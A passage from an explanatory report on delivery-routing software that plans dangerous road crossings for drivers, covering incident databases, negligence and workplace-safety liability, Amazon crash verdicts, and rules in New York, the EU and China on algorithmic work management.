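Small trials of safer software have the same problem. At the invented rate, the old routes would have a 37% chance of causing no serious injuries in a million crossings, and routes half as dangerous would have a 61% chance. A trial without a serious injury would therefore be only weak evidence that the new routes were safer.

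The company can learn much more from events that happen often. If it inspects 300 randomly chosen grouped stops and finds none that require crossing a fast road, the same formula puts the upper limit at 1% of all grouped stops. That inspection might take a few days. The company still has to estimate how dangerous each planned crossing is, but it can measure whether a change removes these crossings without waiting for someone to be hit. Hard braking has the same advantage for measuring danger to vehicles.

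### What public incident databases contain

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm involving AI systems. A web search finds no entry in it for the reports of Amazon drivers crossing highways, but search engines may not cover every entry.

The closest match is *Incident 157* in the AI Incident Database, which describes a lawsuit over a crash in March 2021. The lawsuit alleged that Amazon's AI-powered monitoring pushed its drivers to put speed before safety. The entry contains one news report and records an allegation, not a court's finding. It is relevant to the pressure that can make a driver run, but it is not about grouped stops or crossings on foot.

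The database does include some dangerous routes. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1367* says a navigation system reportedly directed a double-decker bus in Spokane, Washington, to a low bridge. According to the entry's Japanese version, AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1367*, seven of the ten people on board went to hospital after the bus hit the bridge. The operator then reportedly warned its drivers not to use the system's map for directions.

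A bus hitting a bridge is easy to record because it is a single event with a date, a place and injured people. The drivers who spoke to Vice described repeated crossings that usually ended without harm. The database accepts "variants", which are further cases with the same causes, harms and AI system as an existing incident, even if nobody has reported them elsewhere. Drivers could in principle record repeated crossings as variants, but only if the database already had an incident to attach them to.

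If such a database is limited to AI, it could also leave out a dangerous route that came from conventional optimisation, even though the pupil or driver would face the same traffic. After news reports blamed artificial intelligence for the Louisville routes, for example, AlphaRoute said that it had not used any, according to WHAS11's *AlphaRoute, the consulting company JCPS used, says it does not use AI*.

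## Who is responsible for an unsafe route

If a car hits a driver at a grouped stop on a highway, up to five parties besides the motorist may share the responsibility. Each controls something different:

| Party | What it controls | What it may not control |
|---|---|---|
| Software maker | The objective function and the available safety settings | Whether a customer uses those settings |
| Company that sets the route | The stops, the rules for grouping them and often the workload | The traffic, or how the driver crosses |
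| Direct employer | Training, supervision and pay | The route, if another company plans it |
| Driver | When to cross and whether to wait for a gap | The planned stop and the time allowed for it |
| Road authority | Speed limits, signals and refuge islands | Where delivery companies send their drivers |

One organisation can fill several of these roles. Amazon writes the software and sets the routes, while its delivery contractors employ the van drivers. A small courier firm that uses Google's routing service sets its own routes but doesn't write the software. If the firm leaves the side-of-road preference switched off, it shares responsibility for the resulting routes with Google, which chose that default.

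The driver and the company can also share responsibility. A driver who runs into the road without looking has made a mistake, but so has the company if it planned a needless crossing there.

### The case for a duty on the company that sets the route

In negligence law, a duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable care not to injure someone. The case for placing one on the company that sets the route has three premises:

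1. The company can foresee that traffic may hit a driver who follows the route.
2. The company controls the route.
3. The company can prevent the danger at a reasonable cost.

A company that plans millions of crossings can expect some collisions, even though nearly every crossing ends safely and the company cannot know which one will cause an injury. It has a better defence if its map wrongly lists a highway as a quiet street, because it may then have no reason to foresee the danger until drivers report it or the speeds of its own vans reveal the mistake.

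A company can dispute the second premise by arguing that the driver decides when to step into the road. That is true, and no route planner can make a driver look both ways. The argument is stronger for Amazon's freelance drivers, who can now split a grouped stop, than for the contracted drivers of 2021, who had to follow the app's directions. A driver who has to deliver to both sides of the road from one parking place can choose when to cross, but cannot avoid crossing without departing from the plan.

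Whether the third premise holds depends on the road. In the worked example, turning the van round adds 66 seconds, which is hard to call unreasonable. The company has a stronger objection on a highway where there is nowhere to turn for miles, or where the only turn is itself dangerous, but it might still be able to give the address to another van or have the driver use a crossing with signals.

Even if all three premises are true, a court may decline to recognise a duty after considering how closely the two sides are connected and what would happen if everyone in the defendant's position had the same duty. Both considerations helped Google defeat a claim over its walking directions.

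### Rosenberg v. Harwood

In January 2010, Lauren Rosenberg used her phone to get walking directions across Park City, Utah. Foy (2010), in *Woman sues Google over Utah walking directions*, reported her claim that Google Maps led her to a four-lane boulevard without sidewalks, where a motorist hit her. She sued Google and the motorist, Patrick Harwood, for more than $100,000.

A Utah trial court dismissed her claims against Google on 27 May 2011. It did so before any trial, so it never decided whether the directions were unsafe. It asked whether Google would have owed her a duty if the facts in her complaint were true, and weighed four factors, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Utah Trial Court Rejects “Negligent Directions” Claim Against Google* sets out in a long extract from the ruling:

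- **Relationship.** Rosenberg had no contract or special relationship with Google, which provided information to the general public. This weighed against a duty.
- **Foreseeability.** Google could have foreseen that someone following directions along a dangerous road might be hurt. This weighed in favour of a duty.
- **Likelihood.** An injury was unlikely unless the pedestrian crossed without proper care, and Rosenberg had not alleged that accidents were more likely on this route than on others. This weighed against a duty.
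- **Policy.** A duty could expose Google to claims from an unlimited number of people and require it to investigate every walking route. This weighed heavily against a duty.

Rosenberg argued that Google was not an ordinary publisher, because it gave each user individual directions. The court replied that anyone who entered the same two places would get the same route. It did not decide whether the First Amendment protected Google, but counted free speech among the policy considerations.

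Rosenberg also proposed that Google could warn users about dangers it knew or should have known about. Balasubramani (2011) reports in *Injured Pedestrian Can't Sue Google for Providing Faulty Map Information* that the court thought this would oblige Google to look into drunk drivers, dangerous wildlife, broken sidewalks and poor lighting, among other things. Balasubramani adds that even if Google had owed her a duty, Rosenberg would have struggled to prove that the directions caused her injury.

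#### Directions that a driver has to follow

Most of the court's reasons apply less well to a delivery company. The company plans each route for one van on one day, and it knows who will follow it. Members of the public cannot get the same route by entering two addresses. The only possible claimants are the drivers the company sends out, and it already has a list of every stop to check.

Amazon also has a closer relationship with its contracted drivers than Google had with Rosenberg. Rosenberg could have ignored Google Maps or chosen another road, while an Amazon driver who departs from the plan may fall behind. Balasubramani suggested that even a company selling satellite navigation might be treated differently from Google, because it has paying customers and arguably communicates with each of them individually. A company that requires workers to use its directions resembles a publisher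 even less.

The court's policy analysis included the Hand formula, named after the American judge Learned Hand. It compares the burden of a precaution with the harm the precaution would be expected to prevent:

a precaution is reasonable if burden < probability of harm × size of the loss

On the illustrative figures used earlier to set a crossing penalty, six crossings of the 50 mph road have an expected loss of $18. Turning the van round takes 66 seconds longer, which costs 66 cents at a cent a second, and the ten-minute detour adds $5.16. The burden is smaller than the expected loss in both cases.

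The calculation omits the danger of the extra turn and the cost of building the check, and its collision rate is only illustrative. But the court in *Rosenberg* considered the much larger burden of investigating walking routes for the whole public, and a much vaguer estimate of the risk.

One of the court's reasons still helps a delivery company. Utah requires pedestrians who cross outside a marked crosswalk to yield to vehicles, and the court did not want to weaken that responsibility by holding Google responsible too. A driver delivering a parcel on foot has the same duty to yield. But a court could account for this by dividing fault between the driver and the company, without deciding that the company owed no duty.

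These are arguments about how another court might reason. *Rosenberg* is a trial court's decision, so other courts don't have to follow it. It also did not involve an employer or a delivery route.

### When a contractor employs the driver

American workplace-safety law mainly places duties on employers. The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires each employer to keep its employees' work free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To enforce it, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) must show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it.

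These elements resemble the three premises above, except for control over the route. The clause protects an employer's own employees, so for an Amazon van driver the duty falls first on the delivery contractor. The contractor can train drivers to use crosswalks and tell them to split a dangerous stop, but it did not write the software that grouped the deliveries into one stop.

OSHA also has a policy for workplaces shared by several employers, such as building sites. It can cite a company that creates a hazard or controls the site, even if only another company's workers are exposed. Such a citation generally requires a breach of a specific safety standard. OSHA's guidance to inspectors normally limits general duty citations to employers whose own employees face the hazard. Unless a specific standard covers crossing a public road with a parcel, OSHA may therefore be unable to cite the company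 that planned the crossing.

OSHA could instead try to show that the route-setter is itself an employer. Freelance drivers have a harder case, because the Act does not protect people who are genuinely self-employed.

#### Control over the work

Courts in injury cases often look at who controls the work. Under the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law quoted in a Vermont Judiciary document, a worker is an employee if the company directs, or has the right to direct, the "manner and means" of the work. Other factors include who supplies the tools, how long the job lasts, whether the worker is paid by time or by the job, and whether the work is part of the company's regular business.

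A company that chooses where a driver parks, the order of the stops and which addresses to serve on foot appears to control how the work is done. If it set only a destination and a deadline, it would look more like a customer buying a service from an independent firm. But the route is only one factor. If a contractor hires, pays and supervises the driver, that is some evidence that the contractor is independent.

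Proving Amazon's control does not help every injured person in the same way. If a driver negligently hits someone with a van, the victim can use that control to argue that Amazon is vicariously liable, meaning responsible for the driver's wrong. If a car hits a driver during a planned crossing, the driver's complaint is instead that Amazon's own planning was careless.

Workers' compensation complicates an injured driver's claim against Amazon. In most American states, injured employees receive benefits from their employer's insurance without having to prove fault. In return, they usually cannot sue their employer for negligence, though they may still be able to sue another company. A driver might therefore argue that Amazon controlled the route enough to owe a duty, and Amazon might reply that this much control made it an employer and so protected it from the lawsuit. The result would depend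 on state law.

### The Massachusetts verdict and other crash cases

On 22 July 2026 a Massachusetts jury awarded $56 million to Malcolm Carnwath, who was 77 when the driver of an Amazon delivery van fell asleep and hit his car head-on in Portsmouth, New Hampshire, in November 2024. The summary *$56,000,000*, by Breakstone, White & Gluck, one of the law firms that represented Carnwath, lists two claims against Amazon: that it had trained the driver negligently, and that the driver and his employer, Agora Logistics, were Amazon's agents despite a contract that called Agora independent.

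The jury did not decide either claim. Agora and the driver admitted negligence two weeks before the trial, and Amazon accepted legal responsibility for them about a week later. Claims Journal's *Jury Awards 78-Year Old Victim $56 Million for Crash* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying it did so "to simplify the trial and conserve judicial resources". That left only the amount of damages to decide. Carnwath's lawyers asked for $300 million, and Amazon proposed at most $37 million.

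Nobody appears to have blamed the route for the crash, and Amazon's control over routes was at most part of the background. *Amazon Delivery Accident Lawsuit*, a page by Sweeney Merrigan, another of Carnwath's law firms, lists routes among the things Amazon controls. But it describes the dispute in the court filings as being about drowsy-driving alerts from the van's camera system. Carnwath's lawyers argued that the alerts showed how much control Amazon had over the driver, while Amazon called them irrelevant to its liability.

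Both firms have an interest in presenting the case as important. One of the lawyers, Tucker Merrigan, told Siegel (2026) in *$56M Amazon Crash Verdict Beats $20M Settlement Offer* that he hoped others would cite Amazon's admission in their own cases. But Amazon accepted liability only "in this case", so the admission is weak support for a general claim about contractors.

Neither Siegel, in a report published two days after the verdict, nor Sweeney Merrigan mentions an appeal. An Amazon lawyer told Siegel that the company respected the judicial process. Sweeney Merrigan puts the total judgment, with interest, at about $64.3 million.

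In an earlier case in Georgia, jurors did consider Amazon's control over a contractor. *$16.2M Verdict Wraps Trial Against Amazon Logistics Over Delivery Van Crash* (Crisco, 2024) reports that they awarded $16.2 million to a child run over by a delivery van. They assigned 85% of the responsibility to Amazon for negligent training and 10% to the driver, and found that Amazon had exercised sufficient control over the contractor, Fly Fella Logistics. According to the ABA Journal, the boy had been crossing the street. The parties had agreed in advance on a minimum and maximum payment, and the case has since settled.

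The Georgia verdict is better evidence than the Massachusetts one that jurors may disregard a contractor's independent status. But the case concerned a person outside the van and a failure of training, so it doesn't establish that a company must plan safer stops for its drivers.

A newer lawsuit cites navigation as evidence that Amazon controls the drivers who carry its freight. Bradshaw's *Complaint* (2026), filed in Indiana in July, concerns a box truck that was carrying Amazon freight when it hit a school bus. It alleges that Amazon requires freight drivers to use its Relay app, which gives them navigation instructions and tracks their location, speed and progress. It calls this "algorithmic management" and argues that software can control drivers as closely as a human supervisor can.

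No court has yet tested these allegations. The complaint attributes the crash to a driver who was impaired by fentanyl, distracted by his phone and travelling about 30 mph above the limit, not to bad directions. But if a court accepted the argument about software, lawyers could make a similar one about vans, whose drivers receive much more detailed instructions.

### New York City's Delivery Protection Act

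A bill in New York City would require some companies that set delivery routes to employ the workers who follow them. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 518* (2026) summarises the proposed Delivery Protection Act, which council member Tiffany Cabán introduced in February 2026. Operators of certain warehouses that send goods to customers would have to employ their delivery workers directly, with some exceptions. They would also need a city licence, with conditions on safety, training and employment.

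The bill would affect routes only indirectly, because it doesn't tell companies how to plan a stop. If Amazon employed its van drivers, it would have an employer's duty to protect them from recognised hazards, including those created by its decisions about where they park. The city could also deny or revoke a licence for a pattern of violating workplace or road-safety law, according to La Nación's *Zohran Mamdani, alcalde de Nueva York*. During a transition period, operators that still used contractors would have to keep route records. If those records included parking places and delivery addresses, an inspector could use them to count planned crossings.

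*NYC Council bill pits Amazon against Teamsters union* (Wuthmann, 2026) reports that the bill's supporters, including the Teamsters, argue that subcontracting shields Amazon from liability and leads to lax safety standards. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) testified that subcontracting shifts both liabilities and costs away from the companies that run the warehouses. Amazon told the council that the bill threatened more than 40 local small businesses and would undermine safe, fast and affordable delivery. It has since warned that delivery could cost up to $5 more per order, by its own estimate.

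Popular Information's *Amazon's $5 deception* cites a Bloomberg report that Amazon controls where its contractors' drivers go, which bears on who should answer for a crossing planned into a route. The article also relays a finding by the city comptroller that crashes causing injuries rose in 78% of areas near last-mile warehouses after they opened. This finding is less relevant to routes, because the figure alone doesn't show how many areas without warehouses had a similar rise, or whether any of the injured were delivery drivers on foot.

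The bill had not passed by early December 2026. It had 34 co-sponsors on the 51-member council and the support of Mayor Zohran Mamdani, but only the council's speaker, Julie Menin, can bring it to a vote. Streetsblog NYC's *Teamsters Prez Calls On Menin To Pass Mamdani-Backed Delivery Bill* (2026) reports that she said in October she had concerns about its current form. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Warns Mamdani-Backed Bill Risks 5,000 NYC Jobs* describes further talks in December about amendments to prevent job losses, and a possible vote on 17 December.

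### Platform work and artificial intelligence in the European Union

Article 12 of the European Union's 2024 Platform Work Directive requires digital labour platforms to evaluate the risks that their automated monitoring and decision-making systems pose to workers' health and safety, including the risk of accidents. Platforms must also assess whether their safeguards suit those risks, and introduce preventive and protective measures. They may not use the systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or otherwise endanger them.

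For a food-delivery app, Article 12 could cover both a route that sends a courier across a fast road and a deadline that leaves no time to wait for a gap in traffic. It mentions neither hazard and sets no limit on crossings. The platform would have to identify the risk in its own assessment, and an inspector or court would then have to decide whether the platform's response was adequate.

Article 12 protects platform workers, meaning people who have an employment contract or whom the law treats as employees. It does not protect genuinely self-employed couriers. However, the directive requires states to create a presumption of employment where the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls the work. The platform can try to rebut that presumption. States must also ensure that people who work through a subcontractor have the same level of protection as those who contract with the platform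 directly.

It is less clear whether the directive covers an ordinary parcel carrier. It applies to digital labour platforms, which organise paid work by individuals at a customer's request, at least partly through a website or app, and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. An app that offers each meal delivery to a courier easily fits this description. A postal company with salaried staff on regular rounds may not, even if its routing software is just as automated. The EU's general workplace-safety law still protects those staff.

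States had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive is addressed to states, so a courier's claim against a private platform depends largely on the national law that implements it. Even where the law requires a platform to assess risks, the platform may not have changed its routes.

#### Does the AI Act cover route planning?

The EU's AI Act treats some software for managing workers as high-risk and requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for it. These employment rules cover route-planning software only if it meets two conditions.

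The EU AI Act applies to route-planning software only if the software meets the Act's definition of an AI system. Software that only follows rules written by people does not qualify, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines also exclude some conventional optimisation. A program that uses fixed rules to find the quickest route may therefore fall outside the Act. A planning system that uses machine learning to predict service times is more likely to be covered.

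The system must also have a use on the Act's list. For people already at work, the listed uses are making decisions about their terms of work, promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks based on individual behaviour or personal characteristics, and monitoring and evaluating performance.

Giving an address to the nearest van, or grouping seven houses because they are close together, does not depend on the driver's behaviour or characteristics. If the software gave the hardest routes to the drivers with the fastest delivery records, it would probably count as allocating tasks by individual behaviour. Scoring drivers on how well they kept to the route could count as monitoring.

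The employment rules therefore don't seem to cover the most basic case, in which a planner treats every driver alike and sends them all across a highway. The listed uses mostly involve software that evaluates people, whereas the danger here comes from the road.

### Chinese food couriers

*Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System* (2020), an investigation by Lai Youxuan for the magazine *Renwu*, brought similar complaints to wide attention in China. Over about six months, the magazine interviewed dozens of food couriers and others in the industry about the deadlines set by the two largest platforms, Meituan and Ele.me. Couriers described speeding, running red lights and riding against traffic to avoid penalties for late delivery.

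Some couriers also said that the app directed them the wrong way along a road. If so, the route broke traffic rules, and a courier who obeyed the law would have had to travel further than planned. Amazon's drivers made similar complaints, although they were crossing on foot and the couriers were mostly riding scooters. The couriers' accounts can show that the app gave such directions, but not how often.

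Both platforms replied within about a day of publication. Ele.me said it would add a button to let customers give a courier five or ten more minutes. Meituan promised eight minutes of flexibility so couriers could wait for a lift or slow down at a junction. More time gives couriers less reason to break traffic rules, but it doesn't correct directions that lead the wrong way. Ele.me's button also left the decision about extra time to customers, who had no control over the route or the penalties.

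In July 2021, seven Chinese government bodies and national organisations issued guidance telling food-delivery platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" to assess couriers. Platforms were to set more moderate targets for order numbers and punctuality, and relax delivery times where appropriate. National rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies that dispatch work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that allocate orders and set working time, rewards and penalties.

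Neither measure set a specific standard for the roads a platform may direct couriers to use. In November 2024, the internet regulator and three other agencies began a campaign that came closer, telling platforms to avoid shortening delivery times in ways that increase late deliveries, traffic violations and accidents. A regulator can measure all three, and a platform whose directions sent couriers against traffic should perform badly on at least one.

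The campaign shows that regulators still considered delivery deadlines a problem four years after the investigation, but not that they penalised a platform for an unsafe route or that fewer couriers were hurt. To establish either, regulators would need to publish any penalties they imposed and accident rates per delivery from before and after the changes.
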